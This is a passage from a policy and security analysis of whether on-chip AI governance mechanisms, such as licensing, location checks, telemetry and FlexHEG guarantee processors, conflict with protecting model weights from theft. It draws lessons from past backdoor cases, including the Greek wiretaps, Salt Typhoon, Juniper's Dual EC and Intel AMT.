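In February 2015, Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official. According to The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015), which relies on an unnamed former US intelligence official, the NSA installed the taps with the Greek government's approval to help protect the Olympics, promised to remove them afterwards, and then secretly turned them back on to spy on Greek leaders. NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden confirm that the agency planned to send ten analysts to Athens and work with Greek intelligence,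 but they don't confirm the rest. In October 2016, a Greek prosecutor proposed sending the CIA official to trial, according to Statewatch's *GREECE*. If the former official is right, the NSA kept using access after Greece's permission had ended, a risk that stronger protection against outsiders would not have reduced.

*A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, by Spinellis, reports that Blaze saw the case as proof that built-in interception functions become inviting targets. Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, agreed but put more weight on logging and procedure, which Spinellis found severely lacking at Vodafone. The interception function was much of the problem, because it copied live calls, which was the hardest part of the work. The missing records help explain why the taps lasted so long.

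A governance feature could end up like Vodafone's unused wiretap. Nvidia might put location or licensing code in every customer's firmware and switch it on only for exported chips. An American laboratory would then have code on its accelerators that it never asked for and had no reason to monitor.

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires US phone companies to design their networks so that police can carry out court-approved wiretaps. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to China, broke into at least nine US telecom and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). The FBI and CISA said jointly that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and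 copied information covered by court-ordered police requests.

Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the Salt Typhoon hackers got into telecom companies' "lawful intercept" systems, which hold wiretap requests for suspected criminals and spies. Chinese intelligence could have learned from those requests whom the United States was watching. The hackers also reached the communications of Donald Trump and JD Vance.

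The public evidence doesn't establish the privacy group EPIC's claim that the hack succeeded by exploiting the wiretapping system that the law required. In Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), a senior FBI official said that the hackers had entered the wiretap environment, but that it was not necessarily their first way in at every company. The networks also had other serious weaknesses. A June 2022 report for CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telecom networks, and the agency kept it from the public for four years. These weaknesses were therefore probably the main cause of the break-ins, while the wiretapping requirement is probably why the hackers found a file of surveillance targets once inside.

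The US government has been more consistent about requiring access to telecom networks than about protecting that access. After the Salt Typhoon hacks, the Federal Communications Commission adopted new safeguards and then rolled them back. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would set out best practices and independent certification, but companies could choose whether to take part. Telecom companies are still required by law to support wiretapping. A law requiring governance features in chips could also lead to mandatory access with inconsistent protection if it left the features' security to later rules.

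### The changed number in Juniper's firewalls

Juniper Networks sold firewalls to phone companies and US military agencies. In 2008 it added Dual EC to them, a method of generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. Dual EC uses a fixed public number, and anyone who knows the secret behind it can predict the output and decrypt some of the traffic. Documents that Snowden leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had designed Dual EC to allow this. Bloomberg's 2021 investigation, as reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, quoted employees who said the Pentagon had tied some future contracts with Juniper to the use of Dual EC. Juniper chose its own public number, and outsiders don't know whether anyone held the matching secret.

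In 2012 someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced the public number with another, presumably one whose secret they knew. Juniper then shipped the altered code to customers in its official releases. A separate change added a hidden password that gave administrator access to the firewalls. The company found the changes in a code review and told customers days before Christmas 2015 (The Star, *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers*, 2021). Its first fix only restored the original number, and Juniper didn't remove Dual EC until 2016.

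Bloomberg attributed the intrusion to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. Juniper's lawyer attributed it only to a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", and CyberScoop notes that nobody has publicly confirmed who was responsible. The intruders could read protected traffic for about three years, but there is no public account of what they read.

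Poor control of the source code let the intruders in. Dual EC then made their work much easier, because it already contained a way to decrypt traffic and they only had to change who could use it. The replacement produced numbers that looked just as random as before, so customers could not have noticed it by testing the firewalls. Adding a hidden decryption route to a product without one would normally take larger changes, which colleagues or auditors would be more likely to spot. Of the five cases, this one most strongly supports Nvidia's claim that access meant for a friendly party can pass to a hostile one.

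An intruder's gain from such a swap depends on what the key controls, as it does with stolen keys. Swapping a regulator's licensing key would reveal nothing about a model, but swapping the key that approves firmware could expose the weights.

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes another feature with a changeable setting. It would limit fast communication to a certain number of chips, so that exported accelerators couldn't train a frontier model together, and the exporter could update the limit. Someone who took over that setting could cripple a large cluster or remove the restriction. They would not get any weights from it, but the update path would need the same protection as any other route into the chip.

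### Hidden transfers through Intel's remote management

In June 2017 Microsoft reported that a hacking group it calls PLATINUM had used Intel's Active Management Technology to move files between computers without being noticed. Companies use this technology to repair and control office computers remotely, even when the operating system isn't working. PLATINUM mostly spied on governments and related organisations in South and Southeast Asia.

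The group had already broken into the networks, and it needed administrator credentials to use the technology. The management technology has its own network connection, separate from the operating system, which gave the group a channel that firewalls and monitoring programs running on the computer couldn't detect. Microsoft and Intel said that the group had not exploited a flaw in the technology, and Microsoft said its security software could distinguish this misuse from normal use. The function worked as Intel intended, but the administrators' credentials had not been kept secret.

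The lesson for AI servers is that a governance feature with its own path out of the machine could carry data that the laboratory's programs on that machine never detect. A device outside the server, like the one that would enforce the cap on governance reports, could still detect and limit the traffic.

### Why supporters reject the comparison

Supporters of on-chip governance accept that Clipper was a bad design. CNAS contrasts it with the Secure Enclave, the security module in Apple's phones and laptops, which restricts what software can run without giving a government a way to read the owner's data. CNAS published its paper eight months before Nvidia's post, but its argument about location checks still applies. CNAS argues that a server could show that a chip is not in China without learning its precise location or anything about how its owner uses it.

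A wiretap is built to deliver the content of a conversation, so anyone who takes control of it gets that content. A location check, by contrast, delivers a signature and the time it took to arrive. Someone who took control of it could make a chip appear to be in the wrong place, but would have to add a function for copying weights, and a hacker who can add code to an accelerator's firmware doesn't need the location check to steal them.

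The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that under the Chip Security Act, companies, not the government, would prove where chips are. To argue that such checks are feasible, the group points out that chips already send out large amounts of temperature and power data. That data may deserve more of a laboratory's attention than the location check, since it reveals more about the work a chip is doing.

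CNAS's argument is based on what a location check is designed to do and doesn't account for mistakes in the code. A programming error in an otherwise harmless function can give an attacker control of the processor that runs it.

The Salt Typhoon hack also shows that a list can be valuable to hackers even without the content of any communications. A national register of chips would resemble the wiretap requests they found, unless it left out exact addresses.

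### Remote updates, shutdowns and telemetry

We can compare governance features with the historical cases by imagining that an attacker has taken the regulator's or vendor's place and uses the feature exactly as designed. The table gives the likely result.

| Feature | What the attacker could do | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Updates sent remotely | Run new code on the accelerator, beside the decrypted weights | Juniper, whose official releases carried the intruders' change |
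| Remote shutdown | Stop chips, or threaten to | None of the five; closest to Nvidia's single point of failure |
| Broad telemetry | Follow the load, faults and software of many machines | Salt Typhoon's theft of call records |
| Timed location check | Watch for replies and record a false location | Little resemblance |
| One rounded usage total a day | Learn or falsify the total | Little resemblance |

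Of the on-chip governance features, remote updates most closely resemble these cases. In Greece, the wiretapping function arrived in a routine update. An attacker who could send updates directly to accelerators would not need to find an existing function for copying weights, because the update could add one. Operators who install updates themselves still have to trust the vendor. Juniper's customers installed its releases themselves and for three years had no sign that anything was wrong.

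Nvidia's argument against remote shutdown is mostly about keeping systems running, and it is strong on that point. A state that took control of a shutdown system for every accelerator could interrupt hospitals, banks and AI companies at once. Offline licences don't need a remote command, but a regulator can still shut chips down more slowly by refusing to renew them. Shutdown controls and backdoors, which Nvidia's post groups together, are different problems for weight security because a shutdown gives an attacker no weights.

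Telemetry falls between these two, and it becomes more dangerous as the readings become more detailed. A monitoring agent also gives an intruder on the server a trusted program that normally sends data elsewhere, much like the one PLATINUM had. The receiving service would also be valuable to attackers because it would hold readings from many companies.

Nvidia's distinction between optional software and built-in hardware only partly addresses the security risk. An intruder can misuse optional software as easily as mandatory software. An owner can remove optional software, but a neocloud that must keep Fleet Intelligence to satisfy Nvidia would have to choose between its security and its supply of chips.

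## Where governance and weight security conflict, and designs meant to serve both

A neocloud that must run Fleet Intelligence to keep buying chips already faces one conflict between governance and weight security. More conflicts would arise if regulators moved their checks into the accelerator itself. Researchers have proposed designs meant to serve both goals, but most have not been built.

### The conflicts

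Designers of on-chip features for export enforcement treat the chip's owner as a possible attacker, so they try to build hardware that the owner can't open or alter. But a laboratory that owns its accelerators wants to inspect everything that runs alongside its weights and remove anything it doesn't trust.

Sealed hardware also makes repairs harder. O'Gara and colleagues accept that an enclosure might keep a developer's staff from reaching a failed chip, and that false alarms from its sensors could disrupt training. Failures are common in large clusters. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites Meta's report that training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 accelerators was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware faults.

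Remote checks need an outside connection, which the strictest weight security rules out. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how location verification could work at an isolated site. They also warn that the risk of leaks grows as a monitor can read more of the chip. A monitor that reads only performance counters exposes much less than one that reads the accelerator's memory.

Regulators who want to know how a laboratory trained a model need detailed records, and the most convincing records also carry the greatest risk of weight theft. In one scheme, the chip takes snapshots of its memory at random moments during training and stores a hash of each. The developer later gives the full snapshots to an auditor, who checks them against the hashes. The snapshots contain the weights, so the auditor would be handling the data a thief wants.

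A log of each accelerator's operations would contain no weights, but it could reveal the training method in detail. *Technical Options* estimates that such a log would take about 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, so 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte every second, or 86 terabytes a day. Any useful egress limit would block that much data, so the site would have to analyse the log locally and send out only a result. With today's tools, operators who use Nvidia's full confidential computing mode have to give up both the performance counters, which Nvidia turns off in that mode, and Fleet Intelligence's attestation, which doesn't work there.

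Compulsory updates let a regulator fix flaws and change rules quickly, but they can also make a laboratory run code that it hasn't had time to examine. Owners might accept them more readily if designers guaranteed a minimum level of performance that no later update could remove. But if someone found a flaw in the permanent mode that provided this guarantee, nobody could patch it without the owner's cooperation.

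### Which weights are on exported chips

These conflicts affect a model only if its weights are on a chip that the rules cover. US location rules would apply to exported chips, but most AI computing capacity is in the United States. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of global GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China, leaving roughly a tenth in the rest of the world.

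A tenth can still hold many copies of a frontier model, because running one copy takes far fewer accelerators than training it. Gomes also cites a 2024 study of cloud regions, the areas where cloud companies group their data centers. Of the 101 regions with GPUs, spread across 30 countries, 52 were outside the United States and China.

Frontier models already run in some of these places. Amazon and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models from data centers in Europe and Asia, though they don't generally publish which chips serve a given model. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that would use Nvidia systems, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. A lab that trains only in the United States can therefore have complete copies of its weights on exported chips, and stealing any one copy would be enough to obtain the model.

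Many other exported chips hold nothing secret. Gomes describes open-weight models as one of the main ways for countries without large data centers to use advanced AI, and anyone can download those weights without breaking into an accelerator.

Public rules barely address how well a foreign site must protect a secret model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one attempt to set a requirement, the US government's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. From 2026, it would have required approved companies running export-controlled models in a middle tier of countries to limit access to the weights to a narrow interface, so that even a rogue employee with physical access couldn't steal them. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. Export licences can carry security conditions, but the department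 generally keeps licences confidential. Protecting weights abroad therefore seems to depend heavily on contracts between laboratories and cloud companies.

The conflict over owner control is weakest at these foreign sites, where the laboratory and the regulator both distrust the operator, and strongest where the laboratory owns the chips. American laboratories own chips mostly in the United States, where export rules would affect them only if manufacturers put the same features in every chip.

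### Licences that need no connection

An offline licence, like the one in Petrie's firmware design, avoids the conflict over connections because information only has to travel inwards. *Technical Options* suggests delivering licences through a data diode (a one-way link), so that an isolated site could receive them without opening a path for weights to leave.

Each licence could also name the oldest firmware version the regulator still accepts, so that operators would have to update by the time their current licence expired. If licences lasted three months, a laboratory could spend up to three months testing a new version before installing it, but a regulator with an urgent fix might have to wait just as long. Shorter licences would speed up the fix but leave less time for testing.

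Offline licensing has a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. The cost per chip should be low where the hardware already has the necessary security features. But regulators can't tell from a licence where a chip is, and if the chip measures use in clock cycles, its owner could leave it idle to save up its allowance. Licensing also doesn't itself protect weights, so a laboratory would accept the extra code without gaining any security.

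### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

FlexHEG, the design with a separate guarantee processor, would offer laboratories more. The original idea, described in the early memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), was for chips to enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves, with no registry, location checks or inspectors. The memo expressed hope that convincing prototypes could be shown by the end of 2025.

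By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that early versions probably couldn't work that way. A chip can't observe whether its user has malicious intent, and nobody could justify complete trust in an untested device. They thought occasional physical inspections would be necessary, and inspectors need a list of owners and locations, which is the registry the memo had hoped to avoid.

In the main version of the design, the guarantee processor sits on the only path into and out of the accelerator. A laboratory could therefore let its weights leave only in a form that another approved device can decrypt, which would protect them from an operator who copied the server's disks or tapped its cables.

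The processor could also count computation without revealing how a laboratory trains. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed along a single running total, the first would count its own 2,000 operations twice and get 5,000. The guarantee processors would pass along a list with a separate entry for each accelerator, giving the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the list takes up about 30 megabytes, and it can stay inside the cluster. The regulator would receive only a signed statement that the total was below a limit.

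Encryption would use some of the chip's capacity. *Technical Options* assumes about 75 simple operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes per second with its neighbours and perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the cost is

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

Encrypting all traffic to the accelerator's memory would take about 11%, although dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently. These are rough estimates, and Ansari still considers it an open question how sending all traffic through one processor would affect speed.

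The quickest option would be to put the guarantee processor in the server's network card, which already handles traffic between machines. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes four research projects whose separate estimates add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, and estimates that deployment could follow within two to four years if integration proves easy. Building the processor into new accelerators would be more secure but slower. Chipmakers might need one to four years to change their designs, and the older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

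The enclosure is the hardest part. When the report appeared, only four devices held the top rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. They are small security modules, whereas a Blackwell accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape through the protective shell. Nobody has publicly broken those four devices, but the report concludes that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available.

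An enclosure meant to protect weights should erase all data and keys immediately when it detects tampering. One meant to enforce a rule should also disable the chip permanently, or the attacker could keep using it. If the enclosure only erases, a false alarm forces the laboratory to restart, but if it also disables the chip, the laboratory loses an accelerator. Petrie and colleagues propose separating the alarm from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

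If rival states helped design the guarantee processor under a treaty, one of them might plant a subtle weakness in it. *Technical Options* considers sabotage like Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, in which the processor would introduce errors that slow a rival's research. A planted weakness could also leak weights, since the processor has access to them before it encrypts them.

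### Security blocks spread across the chip

Petrie's hardware off-switch doesn't need an enclosure because it makes tampering tedious. To run the chip without a licence, someone would have to disable most of the off-switch's thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits those blocks control, such as the ones that route data.

In the main version, each block stores only a public key, so a thief who took the chip apart would find no secret in the blocks. Remote attestation, by contrast, depends on a secret in every accelerator. The blocks also would not produce any new reports that a laboratory's key server might wrongly trust.

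Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, which Ansari considers a tight budget once designers add protection against side channels and deliberate electrical disturbances. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks would complicate the chip's layout, that a flaw in them could stop legitimate work, and that their outgoing licence requests may worry operators of isolated data centers.

The off-switch doesn't stop anyone from copying weights. Petrie suggests that later versions might license only particular weights or approved workloads. A stolen model would not run on any accelerator with this kind of off-switch unless the thief could get a licence for it. This might deter a company that depends on American chips, but a state could run the model on its own chips. The licensing authority would also need a way to recognise a laboratory's secret weights, which would create another sensitive record.

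### Open designs and random checks

A laboratory can't easily judge a governance feature if the manufacturer keeps its design secret. Petrie and colleagues suggest building the guarantee processor from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for a root of trust. Outside experts could then search the published design for flaws, and auditors could take apart randomly chosen chips to confirm that they match it.

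O'Gara and colleagues say chipmakers may fear that publication would reveal trade secrets or help people get around the security. They advise publishing only the governance mechanism, which would leave the rest of the accelerator closed, including the firmware that handles the weights. *Technical Options* estimates that a suitable processor design would take 10 to 40 person-years.

Random checks also work much better against mass tampering than against a targeted attack. If a saboteur altered one chip in every hundred, auditors who took apart 300 random chips would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the saboteur altered a single chip in a batch of 100,000 and made sure it reached a particular laboratory, the same audit would have a 0.3% chance of finding it. An export regulator can tolerate one altered chip, but a laboratory can't if its best model runs on that chip.

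Another proposal uses three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepts the answer that at least two give. This makes the regulator's results more reliable, because a saboteur would have to corrupt two processors to falsify a report. But if all three can see the weights, corrupting any one is enough to leak them, so the design also gives a thief more places to attack.

### Updates that need several signatures

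A chip could install a firmware update only if a set number of approved organisations had signed it. It would calculate a hash of the new firmware and count the valid signatures from different organisations. *Technical Options* proposes stricter requirements for replacing the whole system than for changing a setting within an agreed range.

Suppose, for illustration, that five organisations each hold a key and a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any given one. If the chip requires only one signature, the thief has a 23% chance of being able to approve hostile firmware. If it requires three, the chance drops to about 0.1%. Requiring all five would make the chance negligible, but would also let any one organisation hold up an urgent fix. If each had a 10% chance of being unavailable, a five-signature rule would delay the fix 41% of the time, compared with about 1% for a three-signature rule.

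The calculation assumes the thefts are independent, but one state might attack all five organisations through the same flaw. Signatures also show only that somebody approved the code. In the ASUS case, a second signature would have helped only if the second signer had examined the update closely enough to spot the intruders' changes.

If a laboratory were one of the required signers for updates to its own machines, it could block a suspicious update, but also any rule it disliked, so regulators would probably refuse this arrangement. They might agree to let the laboratory examine the code and delay installation for a fixed period.

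A related idea would require several parties to approve each large training run. Ansari rates it speculative, the lowest rating. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled what should happen if one of the parties doesn't respond.

### Short reports and physical inspection

Fixed-format reports limit how much stolen data can leave, but each report also needs a signature. A signature looks random, and a laboratory can't round it like a temperature reading because it would stop working. Many current signatures are 64 bytes long. If 10,000 chips each sent one a day and an intruder could fill every signature with stolen data, a terabyte of weights, compressed 16-fold, would take 267 years to leave. *Technical Options* recommends signatures that can withstand future quantum computers, which are longer. The shortest in one of the new US standards is 2,420 bytes, which would cut the time to about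 seven years. A site that combined its results and signed them once a day would avoid most of the problem.

More detailed records could stay on site. *Technical Options* compares this to an aircraft's black box, with inspectors reading the log only after an incident or after a delay long enough for the laboratory's methods to lose their value. Petrie and colleagues describe a representative who studies the records in a controlled room and leaves with only what they can remember. A terabyte of weights is too much to memorise, but a skilled visitor could remember how a laboratory had arranged its training.

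Inspectors can check how many chips a site has, and whether anyone has opened them, using methods developed for nuclear material, such as seals and continuous video. People have reportedly defeated some older seals, although doing so undetected across a large part of a data center would be difficult. Ansari rates inspection as possible today, but it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding form of AI audit, with short-notice visits and destructive hardware tests, isn't yet practical.

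### How ready the designs are

The table shows Ansari's April 2026 ratings of 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the lower rating. Some mechanisms appear more than once because their versions differ in maturity.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud companies' usage records, workload classification, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspection, control of cloud access, export controls, licensing based on reports |
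| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Workload classification that resists cheating, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks in software, chip registries, attestation with commercial TEEs, limits on networks outside the chip, controls on chipmaking supplies |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, workload reports from TEEs, cryptographic proof of training, FlexHEG, attestation that can resist states, hardware off-switches, remote disabling, licensing enforced by hardware |
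| Speculative | No clear way to build it, or little political prospect | Approval of training runs by several parties, networking limits inside the chip, international acceptance of remote disabling |

None of the mechanisms in the top row requires a new function inside the accelerator. Nearly all the mechanisms that would add the most to the accelerator are in the bottom two rows. Ansari rated feasibility, not the risk to weights, but for now the most mature tools are also among the easiest for a laboratory to accept. They do have limits. Cloud records, for example, don't cover companies that own their machines.

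Ansari argues that the technology is least ready where it is needed most, in verifying treaties between rival states. A government can inspect companies on its own territory, but rival states would want proof that doesn't rely on each other's honesty, and the mechanisms needed to provide it still lack prototypes.

### Do the two goals mostly coincide?

Petrie and colleagues make the best case that governance and weight security call for the same hardware. Demand for model security produced confidential computing, including the attestation that regulators now want to use. Amazon was developing network cards that would encrypt all traffic between servers, and export rules were beginning to cover models as well as chips. They expect these pressures to lead towards one kind of hardware, which encrypts everything that leaves it, proves what it is running and resists tampering by whoever physically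 holds it. *Technical Options* gives tamper resistance a lower priority in its research plan, on the expectation that companies will develop the technology commercially to protect weights.

The opposing argument is that stealing a model may require breaking into one device, while escaping a licensing system may require breaking into thousands or millions. Suppose that defeating a chip's protection costs $1 million each time. Unlocking 10,000 smuggled accelerators would cost $10 billion, so the protection would be good enough for export enforcement. But a state that wanted the weights would pay $1 million only once, a tenth of what RAND assumes for an ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency. Petrie's off-switch follows the same logic, since its main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips.

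Ansari adds that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension, and that better engineering alone can't settle the political disputes over who controls the hardware. Detailed checks on how a laboratory trains a model do create this tension, but it is much weaker for an export rule that requires checking only whether a chip has left an approved country.

The argument about scale is the stronger of the two, but it is more about how well engineers build the hardware than what they build. An enclosure strong enough to stop a state from stealing weights would also satisfy an export regulator. One built only to the regulator's standard could leave weights exposed, and a laboratory that trusted it too much might send a model to a place it would otherwise have avoided.

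Timing also limits how much the two efforts can help each other. Even if chipmakers started work on a built-in guarantee processor now, chips without one would remain useful for frontier work until 2030 at the earliest, and perhaps until 2034. Laboratories that want to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 will have to do so with accelerators that lack these designs.
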